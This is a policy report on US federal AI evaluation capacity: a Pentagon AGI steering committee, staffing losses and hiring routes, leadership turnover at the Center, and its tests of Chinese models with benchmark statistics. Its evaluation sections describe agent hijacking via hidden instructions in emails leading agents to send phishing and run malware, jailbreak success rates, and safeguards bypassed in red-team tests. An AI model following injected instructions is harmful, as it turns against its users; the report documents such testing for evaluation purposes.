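Congress gave part of this job to the Pentagon. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed a committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the U.S. Senate bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that by December negotiators had put a version of it into the annual defense bill, under the broader name of Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The defense bill became law on 18 December. It does not define AGI. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking.

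U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) makes the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. The other required members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee has to answer these questions:

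- How is AI likely to develop over different periods, and which technologies could lead to AGI? The law mentions frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chips and the infrastructure they need.
- What are adversaries likely to do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and how can the United States defend itself?
- How would advanced AI change military operations, and what would commanders need in order to override it?
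- What policy should the Pentagon adopt now for evaluating and using systems more advanced than any that exist?

Congress required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and to have it meet at least every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, in a form the public can read, with a classified annex if necessary. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

The committee's main strength is that its members control money, equipment and training, so they can act on a forecast they believe. That covers the last of the four steps from a laboratory to a decision. But none of them is likely to have time to make the forecast. *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), notes that Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget. It says the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and members may hand the work to subordinates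 who write just enough to satisfy Congress. The law also reserves every seat for the Defense Department, so the Center, which tests the models, has no seat.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon may still have acted on time, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on his plans for the committee.

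The Pentagon's record with a similar office gives some reason for concern. The Government Accountability Office found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

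An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the chief AI officer a permanent team of analysts to work with the intelligence agencies on tracking progress towards AGI by China and other adversaries. The team could update its projections with each new model, whereas the steering committee has to produce only one report, 13 months after the law passed. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every six months, it will have more than quadrupled by then.

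## 2025 and 2026: how agencies hire, borrow and lose specialists

When the Action Plan told agencies in July 2025 to recruit leading AI researchers, the administration had spent six months shrinking the federal workforce. Some of the technologists hired in earlier recruitment drives were leaving.

### Who left

Elizabeth Kelly, the Center's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader, as Fortune (2025) reported. That month the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary NIST employees, according to Lawfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) predicted that the cuts would gut the Center.

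NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people. In early March it dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that subsidize semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, Axios (2025) reported. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) counts more than 700 departures from NIST in 2025. Only about 80 of those employees used the deferred resignation program. GAO explains that the program kept people on paid leave if they agreed to resign by the end of September.

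The losses included 89 jobs at the laboratory that tests the government's encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). HSToday's *NIST Hit by Wave of Key Cyber Departures* reports that the Computer Security Division lost its chief, two group leaders and around ten others. These were the colleagues the Center could most easily have asked about a model's hacking ability, although they did not test AI models themselves.

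The Center does not regularly publish its headcount, so it is unclear how many people the Center itself lost. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), puts the Center's staff at slightly over 20.

The federal digital services shrank too. In January 2025 the US Digital Service, a team of engineers who repaired agencies' technology, became part of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. Slodysko and Tau (2025) reported that more than 20 of its civil servants resigned together on 25 February, saying they would not use their skills for the cuts. Days later the General Services Administration closed a similar team called 18F. The Homeland Security Department's AI Corps had reached its target of roughly 50 people in 2024, but some then resigned or accepted the offer of paid leave.

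CISA's losses were the largest. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have quit or lost their jobs since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The acting director planned to hire 300 people, but the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions. In August 2026 House Democrats asked the GAO to investigate, saying little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge. Two months earlier, Executive Order 14409 had told CISA to help develop the classified test of models' hacking ability.

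These figures don't show how many of the people who left could have evaluated a frontier model, and the government may not know. In 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. The 2023–2024 talent surge had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, but there is no public count of how many stayed.

### Ways into government

In ordinary competitive hiring, an agency advertises a job, ranks the applicants and chooses from those near the top. With *direct-hire authority*, which OPM grants for jobs that are hard to fill, the agency can skip the ranking. The *excepted service* covers jobs outside the competitive system. Its most useful part here is Schedule A, a set of categories for which OPM lets agencies hire without the usual examination.

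An agency can also appoint an expert or consultant, or borrow someone from a university or nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It can instead pay a contractor or national laboratory to do the work. The table relies mainly on LawAI's study.

| Route | Speed | Pay | Length | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | Months | Main federal scale | Usually permanent | Full |
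| Direct hire | Faster, though the agency still advertises | Main federal scale | Permanent or fixed term | Full |
| Excepted service (Schedule A) | Weeks to six months | Main federal scale | From 60 days a year to four years, depending on the category | Full |
| Expert or consultant | Potentially quick, but legal review can slow it | Up to about $163,000 a year (2025), or none | Up to two years full-time; no limit for occasional work | Full |
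| Loan from a university or nonprofit | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Agency and lender negotiate who pays | Two years, plus two more | Full |
| Special government employee (a status added to an appointment) | Same as the appointment | May also keep an outside salary | Up to 130 days a year | Lighter |
| Contractor | Weeks under an existing contract; up to two years for a new one | The company decides | Set by the contract | Mostly apply to the company, not the person |
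| National laboratory | Quick if an agreement exists and staff have clearances | The laboratory's operator decides | Open-ended | As for contractors |

The maximum salary on the main federal pay scale is $197,200 in 2026. The job on OpenAI's evaluation team mentioned above paid up to $370,000 plus shares, and LawAI says the best-paid frontier researchers earn millions or tens of millions of dollars a year. A researcher earning $2 million would take a pay cut of about 90 percent to join the government at the top of that scale.

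The US pay ceiling is higher than the top salary at UK AISI, which is £145,000, or $188,500 at $1.30 to the pound. The UK built its team without paying more than a US agency legally could, which suggests that the ceiling alone doesn't explain the Center's small size. Funding to create the jobs also matters, as does what American companies pay the same specialists.

A criminal conflict-of-interest law forbids government employees to work on any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Shares that an employer has promised but not yet handed over count as a financial interest. A second law generally bars employees from taking outside pay for government work. Special government employees are exempt from the second law, so a company can keep paying its engineer during a few months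 at an agency, but the first law applies to everyone on the government's payroll.

Contractors face fewer personal restrictions, but they may not make decisions reserved for the government. An agency therefore needs its own employees who can judge a contractor's advice and, if necessary, reject it. This will be hard for an agency that has lost its specialists.

Security clearances delay nearly every route for bringing in specialists. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, though the restrictions can make it nearly useless. Moving a clearance from one agency to another can take weeks or months. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after several years.

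Only US citizens can get a security clearance, and noncitizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. The national laboratories have an advantage here because many of their scientists already have clearances.

### One specialist, two routes

Suppose that Irene Salter, an American citizen with no clearance, tests models for hacking ability at one of Halden's rivals. On Monday 2 March 2026, Halden tells the Center about its model's attacks on water pumps. The Center asks for Salter's help and applies for a Top Secret clearance for her the same day.

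The Center could appoint her as a consultant with special government employee status. If the legal review takes three months, she would start on 1 June, just before Halden's planned release. Her employer would keep paying her, but it competes with Halden and could gain if she recommends a delay. Ethics lawyers may have to grant a waiver or keep her off the case she came to work on. If she works full-time, her 130 days would run out in early December, three months before a clearance that takes a year would arrive.

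Suppose she had left the company on 5 January for a nonprofit that evaluates models. The Center could borrow her from 5 April, once she had worked at the nonprofit for 90 days. The two organizations would have to agree on who pays her, and the nonprofit might need certification. If this took six months from March, she would start in early September, long after the release. But she could stay until September 2028, and even a slow clearance would leave her 18 months for classified work. She would need to sell any shares in her old company or avoid matters that affect it.

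A consulting appointment suits a short emergency, and a loan suits the slow work of building better tests. Neither would help much with Halden in the spring, because the Center would have needed to hire and clear her in 2025, then leave her in her ordinary job until it called her in.

### The study of surge hiring

That kind of advance preparation is the main recommendation of LawAI's study of how the government could bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks of a crisis. LawAI interviewed people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits to find out where the specialists work. It then compared the faster hiring routes by asking whom an agency can hire, how and how quickly, who pays, what work the person may do, and whom the ethics rules exclude.

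The study concluded that most of the necessary experts work outside government, and that even the fast routes for bringing them in usually take three to six months. That estimate comes from general guidance on borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, not from a sample of AI appointments, so the real time for an AI specialist may be quite different. The study describes its map of talent as a best guess, because companies don't like to reveal which experts they employ. The map also leaves out non-citizens.

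The obstacles it found include clearances, conflicts of interest and federal recruiters who may not recognize a good candidate. Recruiters often look for advanced degrees, but some capable AI researchers have only a bachelor's. Agencies also hire separately, so in an emergency they could compete for the same few people.

The last obstacle is that employers need their experts most when the government does. A university or nonprofit can recall experts it has lent to the government at any time. A company whose own model caused the problem will want to keep its engineers, though it may also want some of them on the government's response team, where they could limit the damage to its reputation.

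The study proposes several remedies:

- Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, with their clearances.
- A national AI reserve corps should recruit outside experts, clear them in advance and train them together, perhaps twice a year.
- New contracts should let agencies redirect a contractor's AI specialists to an emergency.
- Congress or OPM should create a hiring authority specifically for AI emergencies.
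- Agencies should speed up clearances and agree on how to treat past drug use.
- Congress should pay for recruiters who understand AI.

The reserve corps is the most ambitious of these, and the only one the study suggests might be enough by itself. Its members would normally stay in their jobs, so the government would not have to match their salaries all year and their knowledge would stay current. The study considers housing the corps in the White House, the Energy or Homeland Security departments, or NIST. The White House has prestige and has housed technical teams before, such as the US Digital Service. But it lacks the operational staff and systems of a large agency, and a change in the administration's priorities could easily end a program there. Several researchers at frontier companies told interviewers they would be less likely to join a corps under Homeland Security. NIST understands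 the subject, but the Center already had too much to do.

A reserve would have helped Irene Salter reach the Center in time. It would do less for the routine testing of each new model, because that work is continuous and a reservist can serve at most 130 days a year. Reservists also need permanent staff to direct them. A staff of 20 could not absorb 100 newcomers in a week, so a reserve makes more sense as an addition to a larger Center than as a cheaper substitute for one. The study makes the same point about permanent staff in general, but does not address how to recruit them.

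### Tech Force and the Strategic Reserve

By 2026 the administration was recruiting again. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was promoting methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job advertisements shared by several agencies. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

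The largest program is Tech Force, which OPM launched in 2025 to place technologists in agencies for two-year terms. Executive Order 14409 told OPM to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the program. The Pentagon opened its own branch, War Force, in June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

Tech Force had about 500 engineers in November 2026, roughly half of its first goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well," and *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that he plans tracks for particular departments. But NIST alone lost more than 500 people in 2025, and the Tech Force total does not separate engineers who can test a frontier model from those who can modernize a payroll system.

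The US Digital Corps, an older federal fellowship for people early in their careers, graduated its largest class in July 2026. "This government has starved for talent," Kupor told the graduates (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Programs like this may eventually produce good evaluators, but they can't supply people who have already spent years working on frontier models.

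National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, comes closer to LawAI's proposal. It orders an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which the White House says is made up of "top non-governmental experts". According to Horizon, OPM must create a vetted pool that the government can call on when needed.

OPM wasn't among the host agencies that LawAI considered, but it can create new Schedule A categories without waiting for Congress. It cannot by itself give the experts higher pay or a dedicated budget. There is no public count of how many people have joined the Reserve, so for now the Reserve is better evidence of the administration's intentions than of its ability to carry them out.

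Horizon announced its own outside program that month, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to place experienced technical and policy specialists in federal offices quickly. Horizon has not said how many it has placed. Fellowships can pay people whom an agency has no budget to hire. But if donors fund them, an office that relies heavily on fellows also depends on the donors' priorities and may lose its experts when the grant ends.

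### The Center's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the Center. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes. The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic.

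Anthropic declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security."

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department thanked Burns, said it had decided to move in a different direction, and named Chris Fall. The department did not mention Anthropic. It praised the scientific leadership of Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still completing the hiring process, which makes the change sound less like a dismissal than the Post's account does. The Post, which the trade publication MeriTalk also cites, reported that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which would mean that nobody had resolved that issue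 before he arrived.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's statement in April had simply called him the next director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House.

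In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition from China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why both men had left. He said many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to his former employer, and argued that it was dangerous to leave the Center without a permanent leader while Chinese models were improving quickly. His letter relies on press reports, including for its claim that the White House also forced Fall out.

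Burns's ties to Anthropic were a legitimate reason for concern, whether or not they motivated the administration. Under federal ethics rules, officials are generally expected to stay out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless their agency approves. Burns might therefore have had to leave every decision about Anthropic's models to a deputy when one of those models was the government's most urgent case. Any Anthropic shares he held would have been another problem.

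But the usual remedies are to sell the shares and step aside from particular decisions, and none of these accounts mentions anyone trying them. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, whose models the Center tests too, yet the reported objection was only to Anthropic. The decision therefore looks more like a result of the government's quarrel with Anthropic than the application of a general rule. An Anthropic researcher considering a job at the Center would probably have drawn the same conclusion.

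### Recruiting from the companies under test

The government cannot easily avoid recruiting from these companies. Their employees have spent years with models that outsiders see only briefly, and they know which results would surprise a developer and where a developer's own tests are weak. An agency that refused to hire them would depend more on what the companies chose to tell it.

A specialist who comes from an AI company may favor their old employer or be too hard on its rivals. The law deals reasonably well with shares and job negotiations, but it can't deal with friendships or a tester's vague hope of returning to the industry in two years. It also doesn't protect an official from a president who dislikes a particular company.

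Agencies should probably look first to nonprofit evaluators, universities and the national laboratories, whose specialists have fewer financial ties to developers. But these specialists are few, and some of the organizations rely on developers for early access to models.

A larger staff would make the problem much easier to manage. Suppose the Center had 12 senior testers, four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept them all away from their former employer's models for a year. Eight could still test any one company's model. With only three testers, one from each company, two could do so, and one resignation could leave a single person in charge of the result. UK AISI, whose chief technology officer came from OpenAI, has enough specialists to divide the work this way. In late 2025, the Center had perhaps a fifth as many people as UK AISI.

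The rule would have to be the same for every company, and the Center would have to publish it before choosing a director. It should also cover contractors. Under current rules, an engineer who joins the Center may have to give up valuable shares, while one who does similar work through a contractor may be able to keep them. An agency in a hurry therefore has a reason to use contractors, even though the protection against conflicts of interest is weaker.

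## 2025 and 2026: what the Center's published tests measured

The Center kept testing models as its directors changed, and most of its published results were about Chinese models. The Action Plan had called for these tests, and they suited a small office because leading Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, so the Center needed no access agreement.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

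The Center's first report of this kind came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that it had built with universities and federal agencies.

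The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

The security tests showed larger gaps. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models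 did.

Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The hijacking and jailbreak results justify a strong warning to anyone building products on DeepSeek's models. The claim that DeepSeek costs more is weaker, because it is based on a single American model that did similar work for 35 percent less on average. NIST also said DeepSeek lagged in adoption, although downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

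In November the Center tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By spring DeepSeek had a stronger one.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In its report of 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

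The Center ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended, with the model's reasoning effort at maximum, and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check its own set-up. For tasks that required an agent, it gave every model the same simple software and the same token budget.

The table shows some of the scores, in percent. It includes GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the Center tested two months later on most of the same benchmarks.

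| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on known flaws) | – | 21 | – | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
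| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; partly private) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (advanced high school mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 | 95 |

V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate, because the Center ran only some of the puzzles and inferred the rest.

To turn scores like these into months, the Center borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

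p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which here came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. The method can therefore compare models that did not all take the same tests.

The Center then rates the models' ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

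The Center found that the American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

The report's price comparison was also more favorable to DeepSeek than the one in September. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model the Center considered most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The Center would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to please Lutnick.

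### GLM-5.2, June 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months.

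For the comparison, the Center tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off. This required help from the American developers, so the report on a Chinese model depended partly on the voluntary agreements with them.

Elicitation affected the mathematics scores. Z.ai recommended a prompt that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

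GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but when the Center's software searched for new attacks, it found a working one sooner than it did against the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that the Center gave it without stating a malicious purpose.

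GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. The Center scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, since anyone who downloads it can alter the weights so that it stops refusing.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months later, on 14 August, and held back the weights for two weeks for safety work. According to Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed faster than the company expected.

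The Center published its assessment on 17 September. The assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

In Z.ai's own scores, how GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the skill tested. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

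Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They also report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison would be more persuasive if the Center had made it.

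### What could bias the estimates of lag

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In the Center's rows, the lag in months for GLM-5.2 comes from the release dates above.

| Model | Who estimated | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own scores | General | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Center | General | About 8 months |
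| GLM-5.2 | The Center | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Center | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The groups used different tests, so this estimate doesn't mean that Z.ai fell back between June and August.

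The choice of tests is the biggest source of possible bias. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks, but lost clearly on hacking, private software tasks and abstract puzzles. The Center gave the five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would have changed the estimated lag in months. A bank choosing a model for calculations might find no lag. The formula gives each model a single ability score, which averages out these differences between fields.

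To answer the suspicion that it had picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly, the Center said it had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and had not selected any based on results. The set could still have favored American models from the start, and outsiders can't easily check because PortBench is private.

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench the Center found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. NIST has since extended the use of unseen tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's new platform will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

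But private tests don't always favor American models. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post by security researchers, disputes a White House memo about Chinese models trained on the outputs of American ones. The researchers had GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, look for and exploit flaws they had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6. The test had only ten scenarios, so it is weak evidence about hacking in general, but it does show that the Center's result on one private test might not hold on another.

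Equal budgets can introduce bias too. On its hacking puzzles and on PortBench, the Center limited agents to a million weighted tokens, counting each token the model wrote as one and each token it read as less than one. This is a fair way to compare how much models can do with a given amount of text. But an attacker's budget is in dollars, and an attacker could afford more attempts with a cheaper model.

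The Center compares release dates, but an American company may have used a model internally for months before releasing it, so the gap between what the companies can build may be longer than the published lag. Release dates are still the right measure for an official who wants to know when attackers will get a particular ability.

### When the difference between two scores is chance

NIST has been trying to make such tests more consistent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide for developers and testers. The agency observed that common practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge." A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of such evaluations.

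Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

Model B solves 65 of 100, with a standard error of 4.8 points. If the two models took separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.8 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −8 to +18 points. Two equally good models would differ by 5 points or more about half the time, so this test is not enough to conclude that B is better.

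More tasks help, but slowly. A lead of 5 points would need about 720 tasks to count as statistically significant.

A comparison needs fewer tasks if both models get the same ones and their results are compared task by task. Suppose both models solve 55 of the 100 tasks and both fail 30, while A alone solves 5 and B alone solves 10. The totals are still 60 and 65, but the 85 tasks on which the models agree no longer add noise to the comparison, so the standard error of the gap falls to 3.8 points.

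| Design | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, separate sets | 6.8 | −8.4 to 18.4 |
| 400 tasks, separate sets | 3.4 | −1.7 to 11.7 |
| 100 tasks, same set | 3.8 | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| 400 tasks, same set | 1.9 | 1.2 to 8.8 |

Only the last design separates the models. With the same tasks for both, about 230 would have been enough.

Testers can also run each task several times, since a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. How much this helps depends on what they want to know. According to Executive Gov, AI 800-3 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions.

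Suppose model A always solves 40 of its 100 tasks, never solves 20, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average is 60 percent. With one run, the standard error for its benchmark accuracy is 3.2 points, and ten runs cut this to 1.0. An official worried about real attacks needs the error for generalized accuracy, which starts at 4.9 points and falls only to 3.9 after ten runs, because repeating the same tasks doesn't show how typical they are.

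AI 800-3 recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models* for this work. These equations estimate an AI model's ability while treating the difficulty of each task as a random draw from a larger population. The Center's formula for lag is closely related. They can estimate uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if the evaluator specifies them correctly, and they can't make a benchmark representative if its selection of tasks is unusual.

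The Center reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent on the 285 hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 65.6 percent, with standard errors of 2.7 and 2.8 points. The difference is not statistically significant if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, although a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison might show a significant one.

ExploitBench tests models on only 41 flaws, all in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model can earn 16 flags on each flaw, for steps ranging from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. The Center reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, with an error of 0.9 points. One would expect that error from almost 2,000 independent results, or three runs of 41 × 16 flags. But the flags aren't independent, because an attack that earns the hardest flag has usually earned easier ones on the way. The uncertainty about how the model would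 score on flaws in other software is probably much larger.

Two weeks after the Center finished that assessment, its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 a different score on the same benchmark, 24 percent, according to NIST. The difference is small and may be due to chance or a change in the set-up, but it is nearly three times the published error.

### Measuring uplift

A benchmark tests a model by itself. For weapons, officials also need to measure uplift, which is the subject of the Center's draft guide, SP 2400-801. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

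The usual design is a randomized trial. Testers recruit people like those they worry about, for example biology students with no experience of virology, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Everyone gets the same task, time and equipment. The task has to be a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe by similar methods. Graders who don't know which group a person was in then decide whether each attempt succeeded, or score each stage.

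Suppose 8 of 40 people (20 percent) succeed without the model and 14 of 40 (35 percent) succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +34. The testers would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Recruiting 270 people for weeks of laboratory work is expensive, and the developer may release a better model before they finish. Scoring each stage of the work gives more information per person, though a volunteer who gets further may still never succeed.

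Judging risk from this result requires several more assumptions. Suppose a weapon requires four difficult steps and an amateur has a 20 percent chance at each, so that 0.16 percent of attempts succeed (0.2⁴). If the model raises the chance at one step to 35 percent, the overall success rate rises to 0.28 percent. If it raises the chance at all four steps to 35 percent, the overall rate rises to 1.5 percent, more than nine times the original. A trial that covers one step can't distinguish between these cases. Officials also have to estimate how many people would try, whether they resemble the volunteers, and how much harm one success would do. Classified intelligence can help with the first two.

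### DualChem

DualChem, the Center's chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, has 600 questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, on topics such as molecule design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, FedScoop reports. The government chose to focus on chemistry, and Scale keeps the data private.

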